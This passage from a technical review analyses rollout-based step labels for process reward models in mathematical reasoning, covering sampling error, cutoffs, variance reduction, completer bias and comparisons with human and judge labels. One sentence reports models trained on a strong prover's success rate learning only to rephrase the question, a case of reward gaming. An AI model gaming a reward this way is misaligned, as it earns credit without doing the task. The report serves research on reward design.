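They tested the critic on 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from ProcessBench, showing it each solution only up to the step in question. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect steps, rose from 70.8% before the games to 76.8% after the first round and 77.7% after the second. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 62.1% on the same test. (These figures aren't comparable with Zhao and colleagues' F1 scores, which measure how well a model finds the first error in a complete solution.)

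The critic also improved on PRM800K, from 71.0% to 75.8%. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, it went from 54.9% to 60.5%, where guessing would give 50%. But the DeltaBench gain came entirely from accepting more of the correct steps, 68.2% instead of 45.9%, while the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

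## Random error from a small number of rollouts

Rollout labels are based on a few random continuations from each step. If the completer reaches the right answer in two of eight rollouts, another eight might give no successes, or four. Some of the error in these labels is therefore sampling error, and its size follows from elementary probability.

### The binomial model

Take one partial solution and one completer. Each rollout independently reaches the reference answer with probability *V*, so the number of successes *m* in *N* rollouts follows the binomial distribution B(*N*, *V*):

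P(*m* = *k*) = C(*N*, *k*) *V*ᵏ (1 − *V*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rollouts out of *N*. A single rollout, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, has mean *V* and variance *V*(1 − *V*). Adding up *N* of them and dividing by *N* gives the mean and variance of the soft label:

E[*m*/*N*] = *V*
Var[*m*/*N*] = *V*(1 − *V*)/*N*

The soft label is therefore unbiased (it equals *V* on average), but any single label can be far off. With *N* = 8 and *V* = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. The label is exactly 0.5 only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time it is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

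Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same *N* results has a lower variance. They conclude that the error in these labels comes from variance, not bias. That is true if the aim is to estimate *V*, but as *SCAN* (2025) points out, *V* measures the completer's potential, not the step's correctness.

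A comparison of two estimated success rates is affected by the random error in both. Suppose a valid step leaves the true success rate at 0.5, and a team runs eight rollouts from just before the step and eight from just after it. A rule that requires the second estimated rate to be at least 0.8 times the first, like the one Zhao and colleagues use, would reject this step 31% of the time. If the true success rate were 0.9, the rule would still reject the step 10% of the time.

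Training on many examples averages out some of the noise in soft labels. If a PRM is trained on many similar steps with the same *V*, the score that minimizes its loss is the average soft label, which is close to *V*. The average hard label is 1 − (1 − *V*)ᴺ, which is 0.94 when *V* = 0.3 and *N* = 8. A PRM trained on hard labels would therefore learn to score steps 0.94 even when the completer usually fails from them. This fits a result in *Math-Shepherd*, where soft labels moved closer to human labels as *N* increased and hard labels did not.

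### Error rates of hard labels

A hard label marks a step invalid only if every rollout fails. For a valid step, the probability of a false alarm is

(1 − *V*)ᴺ.

For an invalid step, let *r* be the probability that a rollout reaches the right answer anyway, usually because the completer repairs the error. The label misses the error if this happens at least once, which has probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

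| Rollouts | False alarm, *V* = 0.1 | False alarm, *V* = 0.2 | Missed error, *r* = 0.05 | Missed error, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 19% | 76% |
| 8 | 43% | 17% | 34% | 94% |
| 16 | 19% | 3% | 56% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 3% | 0.1% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 96% | over 99.9% |

More rollouts reduce false alarms but increase missed errors, because each rollout gives the completer another chance to repair the mistake. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts almost eliminates false alarms at *V* = 0.1, but raises the miss rate from 34% to 96% for an error that the completer repairs in 5% of attempts.

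With eight rollouts, even zero successes is weak evidence. If rollouts from a step succeed 31% of the time, all eight will fail about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, zero successes rules out only success rates above 31%. Zero successes in 64 rollouts rules out rates above about 5%.

### Choosing a cutoff

The miss rate rises with *N* because the hard label requires only one success, regardless of *N*. A team could require more successes. The table below uses a valid step with *V* = 0.3 and an invalid step with *r* = 0.1.

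| Rollouts | Successes needed for "valid" | False alarm | Missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 5.8% | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 8 | 3 | 55% | 3.8% |
| 64 | 1 | under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

With eight rollouts, raising the cutoff reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. With 64 rollouts, a cutoff of 12 keeps both error rates below 2.5%. Extra rollouts therefore help if the cutoff rises with them and valid steps have higher true success rates than invalid ones.

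But a cutoff of 12 suits only these rates. On a harder problem, where a valid step has *V* = 0.1, it would produce a false alarm 98% of the time. If a valid step on a hard problem has the same success rate as an invalid step on an easy one, their counts follow the same distribution, so no cutoff can separate them.

The best cutoff also depends on how common errors are, so one that works for a model's ordinary output can be a poor choice for corrupted solutions. Suppose a team labels 100 steps from ordinary solutions, 10 of them invalid, with the same success rates as in the table and eight rollouts per step. Requiring one success gives about 11 wrong labels, and requiring two gives 25. If the 100 steps are instead deliberate alterations and 90 are invalid, requiring one success gives 52 wrong labels, and requiring three gives 9.

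### How far to trust a positive label

A hard label treats one success out of 16 the same as 16 out of 16. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much less reliable the first result is. They call a step reliable if its true success rate is at least some threshold *τ*. Before seeing any rollouts, they assume that success rates across steps follow a beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* successes in *N* rollouts, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *N* − *k*. The probability that the step is unreliable is the area under this new curve to the left of *τ*.

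They prove that this probability always falls as *k* rises. To show by how much, we use *N* = 16 and *τ* = 0.25 and assume that all success rates were equally likely beforehand (*a* = *b* = 1).

| Successes out of 16 | Probability that the true rate is below 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 8 | 1% |

These values depend heavily on the starting assumption. The dataset that Li and colleagues study, which contains problems with images, has an average success rate of about 0.86. Starting from a beta distribution with that average (*a* = 6, *b* = 1) lowers the first figure from 95% to 30%. A valid step on a very hard problem can also count as "unreliable", because the term refers to the completer's success rate.

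Li and colleagues use the idea to choose training data. They prefer solutions that contain both positive and negative labels and whose positive steps have high success rates. A PRM trained on the best tenth of the data by this measure scored 65.5 at judging steps that people had labeled, compared with 62.9 for a random tenth and 65.1 for the full set. With a different base model, the scores were 64.6 for the selected tenth and 65.6 for the full set. Simply raising the cutoff for a positive label made the PRM worse.

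### How errors add up along a solution

Finding the first invalid step usually means testing several steps, and each test can go wrong. If *V* = 0.3 after every step, eight rollouts give a false alarm on a valid step 5.8% of the time. With separate rollouts for each step, the probability that six valid steps all escape is

(1 − 0.7⁸)⁶ ≈ 0.70.

So about 30% of these solutions receive an error label on a valid step. At *V* = 0.1, only 3% would escape.

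Success rates usually rise as a correct solution progresses, because less work remains, so false alarms can be concentrated in the early steps. If the rates after six valid steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.45, yet the chance that none of the steps is falsely flagged is only 44%. The first step accounts for most of the false alarms.

Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error at step 7, with *V* = 0.3 before the error and *r* = 0.1 after it. Testing the steps in order finds the error only if the six valid steps pass and step 7 fails, which happens 30% of the time. The binary search described earlier tests the cuts after steps 5, 8, 7 and 6. This gives two chances of a false alarm instead of six, but all eight rollouts must fail at both cuts after the error, so the search succeeds only 16% of the time. Binary search uses fewer rollouts, and if the completer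 never repaired the error, it would also be more accurate, finding the error 89% of the time against 70% for testing in order.

A team that has inserted an error avoids most of this problem, because it knows which step to test.

### Error rates of the paired rule

In *SPC*, Chen and colleagues use a paired rule that requires at least 75% of rollouts from the original step to succeed and all rollouts from the rewrite to fail. If each version gets eight rollouts, the original needs at least six successes.

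If the solver's true success rate from the original is 0.8, the original passes its half of the test 80% of the time. The overall result also depends on the success rate from the rewrite.

| Type of rewrite | Success rate from original | Success rate from rewrite | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and equally easy to follow | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0002% |
| Harmless but confusing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 34% |
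| Error that the solver never repairs | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| Error repaired 10% of the time | 0.8 | 0.1 | 34% |
| Error repaired 30% of the time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5% |

The rule rarely accepts rewrites that don't affect the solver. It accepts about two in a million when the solver's success rate is 0.8. The probability of accepting one never exceeds 0.1% at any success rate, because a solver good enough to pass the first half of the test will rarely fail eight times in the second.

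But the rule also discards many real errors. If the solver repairs an error 10% of the time, the test on the rewrite alone rejects it 57% of the time. The rejection rate rises with more rollouts, from 34% at *N* = 4 to 81% at *N* = 16. The accepted errors are mostly ones the solver can't repair. For example, if half of a set of errors are never repaired and half are repaired 30% of the time, the second group makes up only about 5% of the accepted errors. A critic trained on the accepted errors would have few examples of the mistakes that a good solver tends to correct.

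The rule can also accept a valid step that confuses the solver. In the pencil problem, someone might correctly rewrite "72 pencils remain" as "2³ × 3² pencils remain". Suppose a weak solver misreads this and succeeds only 10% of the time. Because the rule uses only the success rates, it would accept this rewrite as often as a real error with a 10% repair rate.

If the test on the rewrite allowed one success, it would reject 19% of real errors instead of 57% at a 10% repair rate. Harmless rewrites that leave the success rate unchanged would still pass less than 1% of the time. But the confusing rewrite would pass 65% of the time instead of 34%. The change therefore makes sense only if such rewrites are rare or another check can catch them.

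### Getting more from the same budget

Stopping early when the result is already clear saves rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* starts with six rollouts per step and adds more, up to 32, where the estimate remains uncertain. It groups the rollouts by length and by the model's confidence while generating them, then samples more from the most uncertain group. The variance formula supports adding rollouts where the outcome is uncertain, since *V*(1 − *V*) is largest at *V* = 0.5 and small near 0 or 1. But the true *V* is unknown, and substituting the observed rate can mislead. After six failures the estimated variance is zero, yet a step with *V* = 0.1 fails six times in a row 53% of the time. An adaptive method therefore needs a measure of uncertainty that stays above zero when the first few rollouts agree.

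Another option is to change how the PRM learns from the counts. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the PRM predicts a beta distribution for *V* instead of a single score. The mean of the distribution serves as the score, and a narrower distribution means a more certain prediction. Training rewards the PRM for giving the observed count a high probability, so it penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than an uncertain one. For example, if none of eight rollouts succeeds, a prediction that *V* is almost certainly 0.5 gives that result a probability of 0.4%, while a prediction that all values of *V* are equally likely gives it 11%.

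When every step has the same *N*, ordinary training already allows for sampling error, because the usual loss on soft labels is the binomial log-likelihood up to a constant. The paper's criticism that ordinary training treats *m*/*N* as an exact value is therefore somewhat overstated. The new method adds an estimate of certainty. When the PRM chose among 16 solutions, the method improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points across four base models. Some of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. The PRM's ability to find faulty steps stayed about the same.

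Sun, Li and colleagues instead reduce the variance of the labels themselves, with a method called ComMCS (compound Monte Carlo sampling). It uses the fact that a rollout from step *n* begins by writing a next step. The success rate after step *n*, *V*ₙ, is therefore the average of *V*ₙ₊₁ over all the next steps that the completer might write. If the solution's actual next step also came from the completer, the rollouts after it provide a second unbiased estimate of *V*ₙ. These rollouts already exist if the team is labeling every step, so ComMCS combines the two estimates at no extra sampling cost:

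new label = *c* × (soft label after step *n*) + (1 − *c*) × (soft label after step *n* + 1)

For a fixed weight *c*, the variance of the new label is

*c*² *V*ₙ(1 − *V*ₙ)/*N* + (1 − *c*)² (E[*V*ₙ₊₁(1 − *V*ₙ₊₁)]/*N* + Var[*V*ₙ₊₁]).

The last term appears because the next step in the solution is one of many possible steps, and may be unusually good or bad.

Suppose *V*ₙ = 0.5, *N* = 8, and the success rates after possible next steps have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is 0.031 for the first estimate and 0.066 for the second. The best weight is *c* ≈ 0.68, which gives a combined variance of 0.021, about the same as 12 ordinary rollouts. A more cautious weight of 0.9 gives a variance equivalent to between nine and ten ordinary rollouts. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, ComMCS with eight rollouts had about the same variance as ten ordinary ones.

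The spread of *V*ₙ₊₁ is unknown in practice, so the method estimates it from the verifier's own predictions, assuming a bell-shaped curve. It then tries several weights and keeps the original label if none lowers the estimated variance. According to an appendix to *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, these calculations add less than 1% to training time. But because the method chooses the weight using the same noisy rollouts, the final label is no longer guaranteed to be exactly unbiased.

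Sun and colleagues tested the method by having verifiers choose the best of 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem. With a DeepSeek base model, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8%, compared with 23.0% for a verifier trained by ordinary regression. With a Qwen base model, it stayed at 29.0%. A perfect selector would have scored 40.4%. The gain for DeepSeek shrank to 0.6 or 1.0 points under two other assumptions about the spread, and a fixed weight of 0.9 did as well as the adaptive weights with 32 solutions. So reducing the variance seems to help slightly, but not in every case.

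ComMCS is also poorly suited to the step just before an inserted error, because the next step came from the editor rather than the completer. In the earlier pencil example, the soft label was 0.875 after the valid step 2 and 0.25 after the altered step 3. With a weight of 0.9, ComMCS would lower the label for step 2 to 0.81, even though the completer's chance of success from there hasn't changed.

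## Why more rollouts do not turn success rates into validity

As the number of rollouts grows, the soft label converges to *V*, which depends on the completer. A critic's training data needs to label whether each step is valid, regardless of which completer is used.

Some researchers use the name "process reward model" (PRM) for models that estimate the chance of eventual success, and others use it for models that judge whether each step is correct, as noted in a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prefer to call a model that estimates eventual success a value model. They argue that training a PRM on rollout labels in effect produces a value model.

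### What the labels converge to

Let *v* be 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. The average squared difference between the soft label and *v* is

*V*(1 − *V*)/*N* + (*V* − *v*)².

The first term is the sampling variance, which shrinks as *N* grows. The second is the squared bias, which doesn't depend on *N*. Suppose a step is invalid but the completer repairs it 70% of the time. With eight rollouts, the first term is 0.026 and the second is 0.49, so the typical error (the square root of their sum) is 0.72. Unlimited rollouts would reduce it only to 0.70.

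*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* claims that the error is variance, not bias. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, by Xie, Xu and colleagues, argues that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. The formula reconciles these claims because its second term disappears when the aim is to estimate *V*, but is often the larger of the two terms when the aim is to judge validity.

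Hard labels miss more errors as *N* grows, and with unlimited rollouts they would mark every step valid. This is because a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every finite text some probability, including one that retracts the error and solves the problem correctly. Many teams exclude very unlikely words when sampling, which avoids this extreme case but doesn't help with errors that the completer occasionally repairs.

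### Why a better completer is not the answer

Suppose three completers label the same two steps, with so many rollouts that sampling error no longer matters. These are invented success rates:

| Completer | *V* after a valid step | *V* after an invalid step | Labels with a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.85 | both "valid" |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.20 | both right |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.02 | both "invalid" |

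The strong completer repairs the invalid step, so the error is missed. If the solution contains later mistakes, the labels may still mark it as wrong but place the first error too late. The weak completer fails even after the valid step, which gives a false alarm and places the first error too early. The medium completer happens to suit this problem, but it would behave like the strong one on an easier problem and like the weak one on a harder problem.

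A cutoff of 0.9 would give the right labels for the strong completer, and a cutoff of 0.05 for the weak one, but choosing these requires knowing which steps are valid. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the cutoff for every problem at once. On 3 million examples with eight rollouts per step, the PRM got worse as the cutoff rose from 1/8 to 7/8, and they recommend accepting a step after a single success.

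A perfect completer would reach the right answer from every partial solution, so it would never raise a false alarm and would miss every error. A completer that made no mistakes of its own but treated every earlier step as true would detect propagated errors. However, it would still reach the right answer after an absorbed one, such as 96 − 24 = 74 in the pencil problem.

False alarms become a serious problem on hard questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and tested it on *ProcessBench*. It accepted 91.2% of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems, 71.9% for MATH and only 41.3% for OlympiadBench. A model of this size can recognize sound olympiad solutions. When a model judge labeled the same training solutions, the resulting PRM accepted 97.1% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and located more of the errors in flawed ones.

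### Where the labels go wrong

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues studied how these mistakes depend on the completer by relabeling all 3,400 *ProcessBench* solutions, for which people had already marked the first error. The four completers were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen math models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each ran eight rollouts per step, and the first step with no successes counted as the first error. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning. The paper calls the share of correct attempts "self-confidence", though it measures the completer's accuracy on the problem, not how sure it is.

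Labels that placed the error too early were usually on problems that the completer rarely solved. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, while for the Llama models they were spread more evenly. Correct labels were most common on problems that the completer usually solved. Wrong labels on these problems were usually too late, and small delays were more common than large ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that the completer can repair the first mistake but eventually fails as more mistakes accumulate.

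Overall, the labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This measure is strict, because one misleading step is enough to put the first error in the wrong place, but it is the relevant one for a critic whose task is to locate that error.

### Adjusting for the completer's ability

As a remedy, Ding and colleagues in *SCAN* first generated 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems and kept the problems that the model solved often. They treated solutions with right answers as entirely valid, without running rollouts on them. For solutions with wrong answers, they ran eight rollouts from each step until they reached a step from which none succeeded.

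Most steps before that point receive an ordinary hard label. The located error and the two steps before it instead receive

label = min(soft label / success rate on the whole problem, 1).

Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time, and its rollouts from one wrong solution give these results:

| Cut after | Successes | Hard label | *SCAN* label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
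| Step 5 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Step 6 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Step 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the real error is at step 6 and the completer repaired it once, 0.16 is a much better label for that step than 1. However, the valid step 5 gets only 0.63.

Dividing a soft label by the completer's success rate on the problem is meant to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable. For a valid step, a soft label of 0.3 from a completer that solves the problem 30% of the time becomes 1, and so does a soft label of 0.9 from one that solves it 90% of the time. But the success rate is never above 1, so the division never lowers a label. When a completer repairs an error, the wrong step's label is already too high, and the division can raise it further. A label of 0 stays at 0, so a valid step is still marked as an error if every rollout after it fails. The only protection against that is choosing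 problems the completer can solve.

The full method reduced the share of wrong labels on *ProcessBench* from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. The smaller improvement for Qwen fits the earlier pattern, because the method favors problems on which a strong completer repairs the most errors.

Ding and colleagues report that their method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score on *ProcessBench* from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 comes from prompting the untrained model to act as a critic, so the gain includes everything the model learned from training as a PRM. The same base model scored 56.5 after training on the human labels in PRM800K. In a fairer test of the noise reduction, which used 100,000 examples and a 32-billion-parameter model as an additional judge, the method raised the score from 52.5 to 60.8.

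In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain when they applied the method to the older *Math-Shepherd* data. The F1 score rose from 27.8 to 29.1 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM and from 21.8 to 25.9 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Much of the improvement in the original experiments probably came from the new solutions and the choice of problems rather than the label formula.

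Jia and colleagues also trained the larger PRM on the same solutions without rollout labels. Their method uses only the correctness of the final answer and assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. During training, the steps with the highest predicted chance of being wrong count most towards the PRM's prediction for the whole solution. This PRM scored 40.2, although they chose one setting using part of the test set. So rollout labels can be less useful for finding errors than final answers combined with a suitable training method. On corrupted solutions, however, absorbed and repaired errors violate the method's central assumption.

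The PRM from *SCAN* still rejects many sound solutions to hard problems. It accepted 90.7% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the sound OlympiadBench ones, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 87.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. In a small sample of 60 errors, the *SCAN* PRM correctly handled 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors.

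### Removing rollouts that correct the step

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on individual PRM800K steps. They used seven Qwen2.5 completers, then tried to improve the labels by having a judge examine the successful rollouts. The table shows how often their labels matched the human ones.

| Completer | Rollouts alone | With a 7B judge | With a 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
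| Math 1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Math 1.5B Instruct | 66.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Math 7B | 64.6% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Math 7B Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| 7B Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| 14B Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| 32B Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

With rollouts alone, agreement was only 61% to 67%, and the 32-billion-parameter completer did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical models. The team also found a large gap from the human labels at every number of rollouts it tried.

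Their filter targets missed errors. For each rollout that reaches the right answer, the judge reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and the rest of the rollout. If the rollout succeeds only by revising or rejecting the step, it counts as a failure. In the earlier pencil example, the filter counts both successes after 96 − 24 = 62 as failures, which changes the hard label from "valid" to "invalid".

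The paper defines the filter this way, but the judge is also told to decide whether the step is correct, even if the later reasoning reaches the right answer. A judge that follows these instructions could reject a step after a silent repair, or even when the error has been absorbed. This makes the filter more useful, but some of the gain may come from the judge checking the mathematics directly.

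Even after filtering, about 29% to 33% of the labels differ from human judgments. Some of these differences must be false alarms, which the filter can't remove because it only turns successes into failures. The filter can also add false alarms if the judge wrongly rejects a valid step.

To deal with the remaining noise, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and use it to revise them. Where the PRM's score differs from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. For example, a step labeled 0 that the PRM scores 0.85 is relabeled 0.85. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

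Relabeling relies on the PRM being right more often than the label when the two disagree strongly. The paper justifies this by saying that little noise remains after filtering, but in the PRM800K test, only 69.3% of filtered labels from the completer and judge used for the training data matched human labels. Relabeling can still help if most steps of a certain kind are labeled correctly and a few are wrong by chance, because the PRM can learn the general pattern and correct the exceptions. But if a completer nearly always silently corrects a certain kind of error, the PRM will learn that such errors are valid and leave their wrong labels unchanged.

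The results suggest that many of the mistakes could be corrected. On *ProcessBench*, the average F1 score was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after relabeling. One solution in the paper gives the prime factors of 10,101 as 3, 7 and 481, although 481 is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after filtering and 35.8 after relabeling.

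Most of the visible gain came from finding errors, not from accepting more sound solutions:

| Training labels | MATH: errors located | MATH: sound solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts alone | 21.5% | 77.8% | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| After filtering | 41.9% | 78.5% | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| After relabeling | 55.2% | 79.8% | 35.8% | 60.5% |

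Xie and colleagues introduced relabeling mainly to correct false alarms, yet the PRM still rejects about 40% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. Relabeling may have reduced false alarms in ways these columns don't show separately, since a false alarm on a valid step before the real error also counts as failing to locate that error.

### Applying the remedies to inserted errors

Both teams studied mistakes that models had made on their own. In corrupted solutions, most altered steps are invalid and their positions are already known, which changes how useful each remedy is.

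| Remedy | Needs a judge | Effect on silently repaired errors | Effect on absorbed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems the completer often solves | No | Makes repair more likely | Still pass |
| Dividing by the success rate | No | Raises the label | Raises the label |
| Soft labels near the located error | No | Lowers the label if some rollouts fail | Little change |
| Removing rollouts with an open correction | Yes | None | None |
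| Asking whether the step is correct | Yes | Can catch them | Can catch them |
| Relabeling with the PRM | No | Helps if similar errors have better labels | Helps if similar errors have better labels |

Corrupted solutions start from correct ones, so they often come from problems that the completer can already solve. This reduces false alarms on harmless edits but gives the completer many chances to repair real errors. More seriously, *SCAN* accepts any solution with a right final answer without checking its steps, so it would label every absorbed or repaired error as valid. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect errors in such solutions.

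The soft labels near the located error also become mostly unnecessary, because they are meant to allow for uncertainty about the error's position. The paired rule already uses the success rate from the original step, which is a better baseline than the success rate on the whole problem.

Filtering out corrections should carry over better, because it deals with the repairs that inserted errors so often provoke. How well it works depends on how many of those repairs the judge can see. If *r* is again the success rate after an invalid step, and the judge removes a share *s* of these successes, the hard label misses the error with probability

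1 − (1 − *r*(1 − *s*))ᴺ.

If *r* is 0.3 and the judge removes 80% of the successes, eight rollouts miss the error 39% of the time, compared with 94% without the judge. With 64 rollouts, the miss rate rises to 98% even with the judge, so a team that adds rollouts still has to raise the cutoff.

The share of visible repairs could be much lower than 80% for reasoning models. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, models based on DeepSeek-R1 corrected most inserted errors on GSM8K without pointing them out, in the answer after their thinking. A judge looking only for an explicit correction would keep those rollouts as evidence that the step was valid. To catch them, the judge has to compare the value in the altered step with the value the rollout later uses, or check the step itself.

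Relabeling has a particular weakness here because a program or model often inserts the same few kinds of error. If the completer repairs most changed digits, for instance, the PRM will learn from thousands of examples that changed digits are acceptable. More data of the same kind would only make the PRM more confident in accepting them.

### When success is the right target

For some purposes, a PRM should predict the completer's chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Rewarding Progress* for search and reinforcement learning, where the aim is a correct final answer. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution, and penalizing all of them could prevent it from reaching the answer.

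They don't recommend using *V* alone, however, because a step can have a high success rate only because the earlier steps were good. They instead reward progress, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage:

advantage = *V* after the step − *V* before the step.

In one of the paper's examples, a search can keep only two partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another, from a less promising start, raises it by 0.20. Ranking by *V* keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. Adding the advantage to the ranking can reverse that choice.

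The model used to measure progress, called the prover, should differ from the model being improved. Like a completer, it must also be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails both before and after a step, and a very strong one succeeds both times, so the advantage is close to zero in both cases. A prover can be made stronger by sampling *K* solutions from a model with success rate *V* and counting a success if any of them is right. Its success rate is then 1 − (1 − *V*)ᴷ. If a step raises *V* from 0.1 to 0.3, the advantage is 0.20 with one sample, 0.42 with four and only 0.03 with 32. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, four samples worked better than two or 32.

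Rewarding a model for a strong prover's *V* can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Restating the question doesn't reduce the prover's chance of success, so the model can earn a high score without solving anything. When the team trained models this way, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

With suitable provers, search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with a model that predicts whether the final answer is right. In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress as well as the final answer took about a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as rewarding the final answer alone. These experiments measured final answers, so they support using progress to guide a model to an answer but don't test whether it identifies invalid steps. An absorbed error may have zero advantage, and a valid step that begins a difficult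 approach can have a negative advantage.

Other papers have used the same idea. *TreeRL* (2025) rewards a step both for having a higher success rate than the step before it and for exceeding the average for the whole problem. For agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, *AgentPRM* (2025) recommends combining the chance of success with progress. Step-level validity is harder to define for agents, since an action such as opening a file doesn't follow from premises the way a line of algebra does.

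The choice of target also affects how to combine step scores when using a PRM to select among complete solutions. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given the earlier ones, multiplying the scores makes sense. If the scores are success rates, a sound solution might have scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Their product is 0.32, even though the final score of 1 means that the answer is certainly right. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on rollout labels, using the last score alone led to better answers than using the product or the minimum. For PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge, the product and the minimum worked better.

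## How rollout labels compare with model judges and human annotators

Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, compared rollout labels with labels from a model judge and from human annotators. They trained a PRM on each kind of label, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and gave each PRM two tests. The PRM trained on rollout labels came last in one test and first in the other.

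### Three sets of labels and two tests

For the rollout labels, the team collected 860,000 solutions and ran eight rollouts from each step. For the judge's labels, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters, check every step of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, which had 264,000 examples left after the team removed overlaps with the test problems.

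The comparison between rollouts and the judge is well controlled, since only the labels differ. The human-labeled set is smaller, contains different solutions and covers only MATH problems, so its result depends on more than who labeled it.

One test was *ProcessBench*, where a PRM has to find the first error or accept the whole solution. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the right step and *b* is the share of sound solutions it accepts, its score is

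F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

In the other test, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the PRM picked the one it scored highest. Only the final answer of the chosen solution counted.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | *ProcessBench* F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
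| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

A majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, and none of these PRMs did better. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7%.

The F1 scores hide a difference in the kind of mistake each PRM makes:

| Source of labels | MATH: errors located | MATH: sound solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
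| Rollouts | 35.2% | 71.9% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge | 33.5% | 94.8% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 48.0% | 90.1% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

On MATH, a PRM trained on the judge's labels found errors no better than one trained on rollout labels, and its only advantage was fewer false alarms. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the judge's labels helped the PRM find more errors and raise fewer false alarms, though it still missed more than three quarters of the errors. On GSM8K, rollout labels did best instead, with an F1 score of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. Completers seldom fail by accident on such easy problems, so repeated failures are good evidence of a mistake.

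Some of the false alarms may come from how the benchmark turns scores into verdicts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual procedure as choosing the cutoff that gives the best F1 on GSM8K and applying it to all four sets. A PRM that has learned success rates will give valid steps lower scores on harder problems, so a cutoff chosen on GSM8K will reject too many of those steps. If Zhang and colleagues used this procedure, a separate cutoff for each set might have narrowed the gap.

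### Why choosing answers reverses the order

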